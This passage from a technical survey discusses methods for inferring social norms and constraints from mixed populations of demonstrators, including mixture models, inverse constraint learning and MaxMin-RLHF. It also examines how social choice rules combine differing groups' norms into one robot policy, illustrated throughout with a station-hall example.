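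Bighashdel and colleagues also tested the effect of the number of types alone. They compared versions of their own method that fixed the number at two, fixed it at five, or inferred it, while varying the true number from one to six. Both fixed versions did worse when their number was too low or too high. The version that inferred the number was less sensitive to changes in the true number, but it still depended on α. With three true reward functions, α values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, lower values gave too few types, and higher values gave too many. Each result is based on six random grids.

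### How far to trust the inferred number

A Dirichlet process removes the need to choose K, but the number of clusters it produces is not a reliable count of the norms in a population. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) fits a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves to data from a single bell curve. As the data grow, the probability that the method assigns to there being only one cluster goes to 0, when it should go to 1. Their *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extends the result to a wide range of mixtures, including essentially all those for discrete data.

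*Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) notes that the method tends to add a few very small clusters, and reports that putting a prior on α instead of fixing it is a remedy. Another remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of types. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) explains that such a model converges to the true number if the mixture is identifiable. It adds that with limited data, the choice of α may matter more than the inconsistency.

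Small surplus clusters are a problem for norm learning because they look like minority norms. In a second experiment, Rajasekaran and colleagues clustered 25 aggressive and 25 evasive traces from a driving simulator and got five clusters, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 members. The two large clusters corresponded to the two driving styles. The other ten traces were erratic because of the program that steered the cars, and they count it as an advantage that the method set these traces aside. A designer who did not know how the traces were made could have mistaken the cluster of five for a third style.

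A method can also find the right number of types but group the demonstrators wrongly. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, rebuilt Choi and Kim's approach and tested it on simulated walkers who seek or avoid colored objects. With two kinds of walker, the method sorted all 20 traces correctly. With three, it found three types, but the ARI was only 0.58. The grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-seeking walkers only avoided red, and their paths overlapped with those of the third kind. On another grid with all the colors, the ARI was 0.48. Changing α didn't help, because the walkers' behavior was too similar. Two norms that rarely lead to different behavior in the recorded situations will cause the same problem in a station.

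The number of sampling rounds also affects the grouping. In the test with two kinds of walker, the sampler gave the same wrong grouping after 300 rounds with α at 1, 3 and 5, and the correct one after 500 rounds with α at 5. Agreement across values of α is therefore weak evidence that a grouping is correct if all the runs stopped too early.

### A norm for each person, drawn from a common prior

Using types means assuming that people come in distinct groups. Some norms instead vary by degree, such as how far to stay from someone who is praying, and for these any number of types would be arbitrary. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each demonstration its own reward function and level of randomness. They assume that these come from a common prior, which is unknown and has its own prior (a hyperprior). Data from all the demonstrations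 update the common prior, which informs the estimate for each one. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model and its effect partial pooling.

In the simulations, each demonstration had 50 steps and a different reward function. The hierarchical model did better than a model that assumed one reward function for everyone, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The single-reward model slowly got worse because each new demonstration added another reward function to average.

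The drawback is the amount of computation required. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) calls the inference intractable even for toy problems, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximate it by random sampling.

For the station hall the calculation takes one line, because a person's behavior comes down to a detour rate. Let the common prior for that rate be a Beta(1.2, 2.9) distribution. It has a mean of 0.29, the rate for the whole hall, and counts for as much as 4.1 imaginary trips, 1.2 of them detours. Someone who takes the detour on all three trips then has an estimated rate of

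(1.2 + 3) / (4.1 + 3) = 0.59

This rate lies between the pooled rate of 0.29 and the 1.0 that a separate fit would give. It corresponds to a penalty of 2.37, which is just enough to make a robot acting on this person's norm go around.

The prior in this calculation is a guess, and it understates how much people in the hall differ. A hierarchical model would correct the prior as data came in. The table shows how the estimates change with a Beta(0.21, 0.52) prior, which has the same mean and spread as the true detour rates.

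| Detours in three trips | Separate fit | Beta(1.2, 2.9) | Beta(0.21, 0.52) | Two-type mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The mixture does best here because the hall contains two types. When someone detours one time in three, the mixture treats the detour as a slip by a member of the majority, whereas the hierarchical model treats it as a sign of a mild objection. If objections ranged from mild to strong, the hierarchical model would be right about that person instead.

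## Separating rules that everyone keeps from aims that differ

The methods so far either fit one reward function to everybody or fit a complete reward function to each type or person. Neither approach suits a rule that people follow whatever their aims. Suppose no traveler ever enters the station hall's staff corridor, whether heading for the platforms, the kiosk or the ticket office. If the designers fit each destination separately, they have to infer the corridor rule for each type from that type's members alone, and a small type may have too few traces for that. An intermediate approach pools the evidence about rules across types and lets the aims vary.

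### Why evidence about a rule adds up

If a rule applies to everyone, each person's behavior is evidence about it, but one person's behavior reveals little about another's private dislikes.

Suppose the designers compare two explanations for detours around the prayer area. In the first, everyone follows a rule with a penalty of 6. In the second, there is no rule, but each person independently has a 20% chance of a private dislike that is just as strong. A person's detour has a probability of 0.98 under the first explanation and 0.29 under the second, so each new person who takes it multiplies the odds of a rule by 3.4. If the designers initially give the rule a 1% chance and then see five different people take the detour, its probability rises to 81%. If there is no rule, those five detours leave a sixth person's chance of a private dislike at 20%, and only that person's own trips can change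 it.

A crossing is much stronger evidence than a detour. It divides the odds of a rule by 39, which cancels about three detours.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Tan and Ong tested their account of norms as shared constraints on 200 people in the United States, using two short stories. In one, a diner could return a tray or leave it on the table. In the other, a pedestrian could keep a piece of crumpled paper or drop it in the street. The diner or pedestrian then broke the possible norm, and an onlooker either objected or said nothing. Some participants estimated how common the norm and the desires were and how each would affect behavior, and these estimates were used as inputs to a Bayesian model. Others saw the action and the onlooker's response, then judged how likely it was that the norm existed.

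The second group's belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again after the objection, as the model predicted. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgments in the tray story and 0.93 in the littering story. A model with norms but no desires had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.46. Removing norms instead of desires lowered the correlation to 0.77 in the littering story but made no difference in the tray story, so the evidence for the full model comes mainly from the littering story. Many participants were also sure of the norm before anyone had acted. Each story had one actor and one onlooker, so the experiment didn't test how people combine evidence from a crowd or what they conclude when the crowd is divided.

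### Learning a list of rules by watching

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends the idea to many possible rules at once. It uses a Markov game, a simulated world in which several agents act at the same time, each with its own reward function. The agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A norm is a yes-or-no test of behavior that the agents collectively pass at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the allowed rate of violations.

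The learner begins with a low probability for each of 68 candidate rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" or "if you are a cleaner, clean the river when it gets dirty". For each candidate, it works out how the others would plan their actions if the rule held. It then uses the noisy-choice model and Bayes' theorem to update the rule's probability from what they did. To keep the computation manageable, the learner updates each rule as if it were the only one.

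In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It accepted a rule if it gave that rule a probability of at least 0.95. After 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the real rules. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that trial-and-error methods need to learn norms. But only 32% of the rules the learner had accepted were real, or about two false rules for each true one. That share had been 47% a quarter of the way through, so the learner went on to add false rules faster than true ones.

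Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones. Others prohibited things that were allowed but never happened. For example, the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was very dirty, and the learner concluded that moving about then was forbidden. The learner also gave one real rule an average probability of only 0.4. That rule required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to catch up with the cleaner first and often failed.

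Rules for a single role were harder to pass on because fewer agents demonstrated them. When novices replaced experienced agents, a ban on taking too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the role-specific duties sometimes died out with lifespans of 600 steps. A minority norm has the same disadvantage, since most of the people a learner observes don't demonstrate it.

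In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, language models learned little from watching others. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that agents must keep a distance of more than 6 from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves by other agents that broke this rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after being penalized for a move of its own. Telling the model the real norm raised the share of episodes it finished without a violation from 44.0% to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was inferring the norm.

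### Forbidden states instead of penalties

A learner that chooses rules from a list can find only those on it. Inverse constraint learning instead infers the constraint directly, usually as a set of states that demonstrators never enter or a limit on some quantity summed over a demonstration. It assumes that each demonstrator scores as highly as possible while respecting the constraint.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a seemingly simpler approach, adding one shared penalty to everybody's reward function, can fail when the constraint is a limit on total cost. If two demonstrators have different aims, there may be no single penalty that makes both of their behaviors optimal. For instance, a penalty just large enough to hold a hurried traveler to the limit could keep a relaxed one far below it.

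Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, combine a shared set of forbidden states with a mixture of aims. Their model of a trace that stays out of the forbidden set C is

P(trace) = ρ₁ · exp(r₁(trace)) / Z₁(C) + … + ρ_K · exp(r_K(trace)) / Z_K(C)

Any trace that enters C has probability zero. This is the usual mixture with one change: Zₖ(C), the sum that makes type k's probabilities add up to one, covers only traces that avoid C. Forbidding a state therefore shrinks the sum and makes every remaining trace more probable. The method repeats these steps:

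1. Compute each trace's responsibilities and refit each type's share and reward weights, as in ordinary EM, but with the current forbidden states ruled out.
2. List the states that no demonstrator visited. These are the only candidates, because forbidding a visited state would make an observed trace impossible.
3. For each candidate, compute the likelihood of all the traces if that state were forbidden too.
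4. Forbid the best candidate if it raises the average log-likelihood per trace by more than a threshold, then look for another. When no candidate passes, return to step 1.

To see what the threshold does, suppose each traveler chooses between the staff corridor and the hall, and nobody takes the corridor. The gain from forbidding the corridor depends on how useful it would have been.

| Reward from the corridor, relative to the hall | Expected to avoid it without a rule | Gain in log-likelihood per trace |
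|---|---|---|
| 1 higher | 27% | 1.31 |
| equal | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 lower | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 lower | 98% | 0.02 |

Shah and colleagues call setting the threshold arguably the most critical step, and they tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2. At 0.01, the method would forbid the corridor in every row, including the last, where people have almost no reason to use it. At 2, it would miss the rule even in the first row, where almost three-quarters of travelers would otherwise have taken the corridor.

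### What the types contributed

The experiments used small grids with patches of grass, rock and water. The method learned from twenty unlabeled traces, ten from a walker who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rock. Neither walker could enter the water. On a grid of 25 cells, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If each cell is marked either forbidden or allowed, this error is the share of cells marked wrongly, so 0.027 means less than one wrong cell in 25, and 0.25 means about six.

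An ablation in the same paper suggests that the improvement did not come from using two types. Shah and colleagues ran their method with one type and with two on 50 randomly generated sets of traces.

| | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of inferred constraints that were real | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of real constraints found | 0.935 | 0.955 |
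| F1, which combines the two shares | 0.891 | 0.907 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, since the standard deviation of F1 was 0.155 with one type and 0.129 with two. A version that did not account for different aims also had about the same error as the headline result. Most of the advantage over the earlier methods must therefore come from something other than accounting for different aims.

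Shah and colleagues point out that two types explain the traces significantly better, in the statistical sense, than one. The difference is 0.033 in log-likelihood per trace. For 20 traces, that lowers the likelihood term of the BIC by 1.3, but each extra parameter adds 3.0, so one type would have had the lower BIC.

The version with one type may do so well here because both versions start from the same candidates, the cells that nobody entered. The types affect only which of those cells pass the threshold. Designers who want only the shared rules may be able to skip the types, but they would still need them to predict where people will go.

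The method also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither walker had gone there. These errors became slightly more common as the grid grew from 25 to 100 cells and the same 20 traces covered less of it. In a station, a robot that made this mistake would avoid quiet corners. This would waste time but offend nobody, so it is less serious than missing a rule.

The result is also ambiguous because the method accounted for the avoidance of water twice, by giving water a negative weight in both types' fitted reward functions and by marking the water cells as forbidden. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that inferring rewards and constraints together makes both harder to identify. Most methods in the field avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is known.

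### Using varied aims to locate a rule

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, make that assumption and use the differences between aims to learn the shared constraints. If the learner knows what each demonstrator wanted, it can work out the best way to get it. Where the demonstrator did something less rewarding, the better option was probably forbidden.

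The method alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy for each task under the current constraint, then looks for a new constraint that the demonstrators respect but those policies violate as much as possible. It stops when it can no longer find a constraint that separates the policies from the demonstrators.

A method that learns rules from demonstrations of only one task can end up forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. Someone who walks from the main door to the kiosk gives no information about whether the far side of the hall is off limits. People heading elsewhere provide that information, because they have reasons to enter places that others didn't need to.

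Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for it. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different starts and goals. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Learning a single constraint from all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

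Recovering a constraint completely takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues show that if the constraint can have a different value for every action in every situation, complete recovery would take as many distinct demonstrators as there are pairs of situation and action, or 125 for a grid of 25 cells with five actions. The constraint would also have to hold back each demonstrator. Kim and colleagues argue that a robot doesn't need this much variety, because it only has to behave safely on tasks like those it has seen.

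Even a well-learned constraint may differ from the rule people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods recover a larger set of states to avoid, including those from which a violation is no longer avoidable. For example, a traveler running toward the prayer area with a heavy cart may be unable to stop in time, so careful travelers slow down earlier. The learned constraint would include that safety margin, which could be too large for a robot with better brakes.

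Lindner and colleagues identify safe behavior without knowing anyone's reward. They describe each demonstrator by average feature totals, such as time spent in each part of the hall, and treat any mixture of these totals as safe. If every demonstrator stays within a limit on the totals, any mixture does too. They prove that without further assumptions, no larger set can guarantee safety. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to such mixtures may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues also assume that every demonstrator is safe, which is a more serious problem for a mixed population. If one traveler walks through the people praying, their safe set includes that behavior.

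### When the rules themselves differ

All these methods assume that people share their rules but differ in their aims. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that all demonstrators have the same known reward and that each type has its own constraints, as when trucks have to keep a greater distance than cars.

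The method first estimates how often each type takes each action in each situation. It then assigns each whole trace to the type that makes it most probable, because two types can act alike at any single moment. For each group, it infers which actions are permitted and trains a policy to act within those limits. The new policies improve the estimates for the next round.

In one test, two types of simulated running robot had opposite no-go zones. The method learned policies that never entered the wrong zone. Policies from two methods that fitted a single constraint to all the traces violated one type's rule every time and the other's at least half the time. In a harder test with swimming robots, the method's violation rates were 55% and 28%. Qiao and colleagues also mislabeled 20% of the traces in the first round, which had little effect on the final result.

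The method treats all types as equally common, so it is more likely than EM to assign people to a small group. In the station hall, it would give someone who takes one detour an 89% chance of belonging to the minority, while using the true shares would give 67%.

The choice between these methods depends mostly on what the designers are willing to assume.

| Method | Aims | Rules | Result in the 80–20 hall |
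|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | differ, learned | shared | no rule about the prayer area |
| Kim and colleagues | differ, known | shared | no rule about the prayer area |
| Lindner and colleagues | differ, unknown | shared | crossing counts as safe |
| Qiao and colleagues | same, known | separate for each type | may find the minority's rule |

Designers who assume that everyone shares the same rules will mistake a norm held by only one group for a preference. If they instead assume that everyone has the same aims, they may conclude that people who go to the kiosk are obeying a rule against going straight to the platforms.

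### A rule that most people break

Like Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm, Shah and colleagues' method cannot find a prohibition that anyone has broken. In the station hall, 71 of the 100 people walked through the prayer area, so the method finds no rule there. More data would not help, because when most people ignore a rule, more data will contain more violations.

The Bayesian version gives the same result. The 29 detours and 71 crossings lower the odds of a rule that everyone follows by a factor of about 10⁹⁸. Under Oldenburg and Tan's definition, keeping out of the area would count as a norm only if ε were at least 0.71, and almost any habit would count as a norm with that much tolerance.

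A rule expressed as a forbidden state can be lost even when everyone supports the norm, because a single crossing is enough to remove it. A person with a penalty of 6 still crosses 2% of the time, so if all 100 people held the norm, the chance that at least one of them crossed would be 84%. Sorting people correctly first does not fully solve the problem. If the 20 members of the minority each made three trips, the chance of at least one crossing in those 60 trips would be about two in three.

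A norm that people sometimes break is better represented as a penalty or a soft constraint, which limits how often something happens instead of ruling it out. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives a method for learning soft constraints, but it requires a known reward, learns only one constraint and leaves multiple demonstrators to future work.

A group's norm can still be a shared rule if it is visible who belongs to the group. Oldenburg and Tan's rules can refer to an agent's role, so everyone can agree that cleaners must clean the river, including those who never clean it themselves. Similarly, other people could cross the prayer area any number of times without providing evidence against a rule such as "members of this group keep out of the prayer area." But the robot cannot see who belongs to the minority, so it would have to infer membership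 from behavior.

The designers can test separately for each rule whether all types share the same penalty. They would fit the mixture once with one shared penalty and once with a separate penalty for each type, and keep the simpler version unless the other predicts new people's traces clearly better. Nobody enters the staff corridor, so one shared penalty is enough there, and every traveler's trace helps to estimate it. For the prayer area, two penalties already fit the counts from three trips per person much better than one, so the designers should keep that penalty specific to each type and decide separately whose rule the robot should follow.

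## Choosing one policy for everyone

Suppose the designers of the station robot have recovered the two penalties and the 80–20 split, but the robot cannot identify which group a person belongs to. It has to behave the same way toward everyone, so the designers need a rule for combining the norms into one policy.

### Why a distribution turns back into an average

The usual rule is to maximize expected reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show what this does to a distribution over norms. Let f(s, a) be the fraction of its time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. If the reward function rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the policy's expected reward is

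Σᵢ pᵢ · Σ f(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) · (Σᵢ pᵢ · rᵢ(s, a))

The sums without an index run over all situations and actions. The two sides are equal because f depends only on what the robot does, not on which norm is correct. The expression in brackets is a single reward function, called the merged reward. The best policy for the merged reward is also the best policy for the whole distribution.

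In the station hall, the merged penalty is the average, 1.2, so the robot crosses rather than take the detour, which loses 2. Its choice depends only on the mean penalty, so it would do the same if all 100 people had a penalty of 1.2, or if 98 had none and 2 had a penalty of 60.

The rest of the distribution matters if the robot can ask before each trip whether the one person it is about to pass has the norm. It would then take the detour one time in five and lose 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, instead of 1.2. If everyone had a penalty of 1.2, asking would be worthless, because the answer would never change the route. The merged reward is the same in both halls, so a planner that has only the merged reward cannot tell when asking is worthwhile.

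Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the merged reward to imitate one driver of unknown style, so only one of the candidate reward functions was right. In the hall, each penalty is right for different people. Merging the rewards there means weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, which is a moral choice as well as a way of handling uncertainty.

### Other rules for the same hall

The max-min rule is to choose the policy whose worst-off group does best. Crossing carries a penalty of 6 for the minority, and a detour carries a penalty of at most 2 for anyone, so the robot takes the detour.

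The robot could also pick a norm at random to follow on each trip, with each norm's probability equal to its group's share. It would then cross 80% of the time.

Nash welfare is a compromise between averaging and max-min. It multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, which penalizes leaving anyone with very little. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first option has the higher product. The product depends on which outcome counts as zero utility, and the table uses a loss of 6.

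| Rule | Robot crosses | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | always | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Sampling by share | 80% of trips | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.36 |
| Nash welfare | 40% of trips | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.68 |
| Max-min | never | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Max-min protects the minority completely here, but it doesn't account for group size. If only one person in 100 had the norm, crossing would cost 0.06 on average and a detour would cost 2, yet the robot would still take the detour. The rule therefore gives a lot of power to any group the learner identifies by mistake.

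Sampling by share seems fair because each norm is followed some of the time. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) compares it with other policies in a small example where two people gain only from one option and a third gains only from another. Choosing the first option two-thirds of the time matches the shares, choosing each option half the time gives everyone the same expected reward, and always choosing the first option gives the highest total reward. Economists call sampling by share random dictatorship, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences.

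In the station hall, however, sampling reduces the minority's loss only from 6 to 5.2. It is also a poor way to handle norms. According to Bicchieri, people follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it. A robot that publicly breaks the norm on four trips out of five weakens that expectation.

Randomizing helps more when every fixed choice leaves someone with nothing, as in the example with three people. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a study of fairness in decisions about people, found that randomized policies brought the largest gains when the aim was equality between groups. The hall already has a route that nobody finds terrible, so a lottery would not improve the max-min result there.

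The argument for Nash welfare uses a different standard of fairness, that no group should be able to object to the policy. A group can object if it would do better by controlling only its proportional share of the decisions. With utilities measured from a loss of 6, the minority gets 0 from a robot that always crosses. If the minority controlled 20% of the trips and got nothing from the rest, it would get 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it can object. Under Nash welfare it gets 2.4, so it can't. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested this on a small tree of possible sentences. No group could object to the Nash policy, however polarized the simulated people were, but the policy with the highest total utility became very open to objections as polarization grew.

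### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to language models. Developers often tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of answers and then trains the model to score highly on it. Their theorem concerns the gap between what a group would get from a model tuned to its own reward function and what it gets from a model tuned to the pooled one:

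gap ≥ C · ε · (1 − share)

ε measures how far the group's preferences are from everyone else's, and share is the group's share of the population. C combines technical constants and gets smaller as developers penalize departures from the original model more strongly. The minimum loss is therefore larger for small or unusual groups. But it grows slowly as a group shrinks, since the last factor is 0.5 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.9 for one that makes up a tenth.

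Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward function. A max-min policy changes who bears the loss but, like any single policy, cannot give two opposed groups what each would choose for itself.

The method first uses a version of EM that assigns each annotator to the single reward model that best fits all of that person's comparisons, then refits each reward model to the people assigned to it. It then trains the language model. Each training step finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

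The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, with movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Tuning on a pooled reward function gave positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min gave reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to settle because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas a robot cannot both cross the prayer area and go around it.

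The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following written descriptions of what each group preferred. For each of three pairs of groups, the training data came from 60 simulated users, split evenly between the two groups. By the fourth iteration, EM had put every user in the right group.

The table shows the first pair. Accuracy is the share of a group's comparisons that the pooled reward model predicts correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the group's preferences, chose the tuned model's answer over the original model's.

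| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. At ten to one, tuning on the pooled reward produced a model that the minority liked less than the original, with a win rate of 45.1%, compared with 60.0% for max-min.

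That comparison probably overstates the benefit of max-min. The paper gives no ratio for the max-min result but describes the users as evenly split, so the fairer baseline is the pooled model at 1:1, which won 52.0% for the same group. Against that baseline, max-min gained 8 percentage points for the second group in the first pair, but only 2 and 3 points in the other two pairs. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that pooling fails small groups, but weaker evidence that max-min fixes the problem.

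### When the worst-off group is also small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) later repeated the movie-review experiment with different minority shares in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They found that max-min brought the minority near parity with the majority only when the minority's share was at least about 20%. This is because max-min relies on a separate reward function for each group, and a small group supplies few comparisons to estimate it from. Their analysis assumes that the learner knows who belongs to which group, so the problem would remain even if the clustering were perfect.

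Their alternative keeps the max-min rule but estimates part of the reward function from everybody's data, assuming that groups share some preferences. They compared the methods on movie reviews, math problems and single-turn dialogue. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. For the math problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted each step explained. The table gives the minority's average scores on these two tasks.

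| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Math, max-min | Math, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Both methods scored well below a max-min policy trained on the true reward functions, which reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. Shared features helped most when the minority was very small. On math problems, separate reward functions did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and sharing features pulled its estimates toward the majority.

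Mukherjee and colleagues also state that the worst-off group under max-min is the one with the flattest preferences, meaning the one whose reward function discriminates least between answers. This cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores can change which group scores lowest without changing how flat any group's preferences are. In the station hall, the majority has the flatter preferences, splitting 88 to 12 between the routes while the minority splits 2 to 98, but a robot that crosses hurts the minority.

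Max-min is still mainly a research method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the approaches that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, and describes some of the work connecting these approaches to social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

### What choices cannot reveal about intensity

The problem with constants is more general, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* turns it into a theorem against max-min. The proof goes as follows:

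1. In the noisy-choice model, choices depend only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to all of one type's scores therefore changes none of its choices, and no amount of data can reveal the constant.
2. A rule for combining scores should therefore rank the options in the same way whatever constant each type has.
3. If scores can take a wide enough range of values, this requires that the combined score of one option minus that of another depend only on how much each type's score differs between the two.
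4. Effects of this kind add up, so that a change of r followed by a change of Δ has the same effect as a single change of r + Δ. If the rule is also continuous, it must be a weighted sum of the types' scores, plus a constant.

A rule that always ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum would also qualify, but the theorem excludes max-min and Nash welfare. The paper recommends the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

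In the station hall, the minority scores crossing at −6 and a detour at −2, so a max-min robot takes the detour. Adding 6 to both scores makes them 0 and +4. The difference is still 4, so the minority takes the detour 98% of the time in either case. But the worst score for crossing is now 0, and the worst for a detour is the majority's −2, so the robot crosses. The detour spares the minority a harm under the first scores and gives it a benefit under the second. The minority's behavior fits both, so it can't settle which choice the robot should make. The average prefers crossing by 0.8 in both cases.

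Nash welfare has the same weakness. If the designers set the zero point at a loss of 10 instead of a loss of 6, the Nash robot would cross on 80% of trips instead of 40%.

A robot can still give weight to the worst-off group by measuring regret, which is how much worse each group does than under its own favorite option. The constants cancel in this comparison. The detour gives the majority a regret of 2, and crossing gives the minority a regret of 4, so a robot that minimizes the largest regret takes the detour. If it may randomize, it crosses on a third of its trips, and both groups have an average regret of 1.33. Chidambaram and colleagues use a rule of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover it because a route's regret depends on which other routes are available. That dependence also means that opening or closing one route can change the ranking of the others.

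Averaging avoids the problem of constants, but it still requires comparing how strongly different people feel. The theorem assumes that all types share the same choice function, including its level of randomness. If that level can differ, choices determine only the product of β and the reward. If the minority's scores were three times as large (−18 for crossing and −6 for a detour) and its β were a third instead of 1, its choices would be the same. But the average loss would be 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 from crossing and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 from a detour, so averaging would make the robot take the detour. The decision changes once the minority's scores are more than twice as large as assumed. Counting each member of the minority as more than two people would have the same effect.

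| Rule | Add a constant to one group's scores | Multiply one group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | same decision | decision can change |
| Smallest worst regret | same decision | decision can change |
| Nash welfare | decision can change | same decision |
| Max-min | decision can change | decision can change |
| Sampling by share | same decision | same decision |
| Voting on rankings | same decision | same decision |

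The last two rules avoid both problems because they ignore how strong a preference is. Under either rule, a religious objection counts the same as a slight dislike of walking.

Researchers who average have to fix the scale in some other way. Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's list of weights to length 1 before averaging, and acknowledges that this requires choosing a common normalization. Scaling can strongly affect the result. If the robot's designers scaled each group's scores so that its best and worst routes were 1 apart, averaging would become a majority vote between the two routes, and the minority's stronger feelings would no longer count.

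A more natural unit for the hall is extra walking distance. The designers can move the barriers, observe how far people will walk to avoid the prayer area, and express each group's penalty as a distance. They can compare those distances between groups only if an extra meter is equally unwelcome to everyone, which is doubtful if many of the worshippers are old. They can check the decision by recomputing it with the minority's scores at half and twice their estimated size. Doubling the scores produces a tie, so the case for crossing is not very robust.

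All of these calculations require data on individuals. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types and so to apply any of these rules. But real datasets often have little data on each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites one with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over many questions.

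Even *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which favors the average, describes the choice of rule as a social and policy question and accepts that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. The robot's designers could do this openly by stating how much weight each person gets. Explicit weights would be easier to defend than a max-min rule whose result depends on an unstated zero point.

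### Looking for agreement

These rules all choose from a fixed set of options, but people who negotiate can find new ones. Suppose discussion reveals that the minority objects to crossing only when people are praying, which is half the time. Its penalty for crossing is 12 then and 0 otherwise. A robot that takes the detour only during prayers gives everyone an average penalty of 1. This policy is better than always crossing under the average rule, and better than always taking the detour under the max-min rule. The designers would have found it in the traces only if they had recorded when people were praying.

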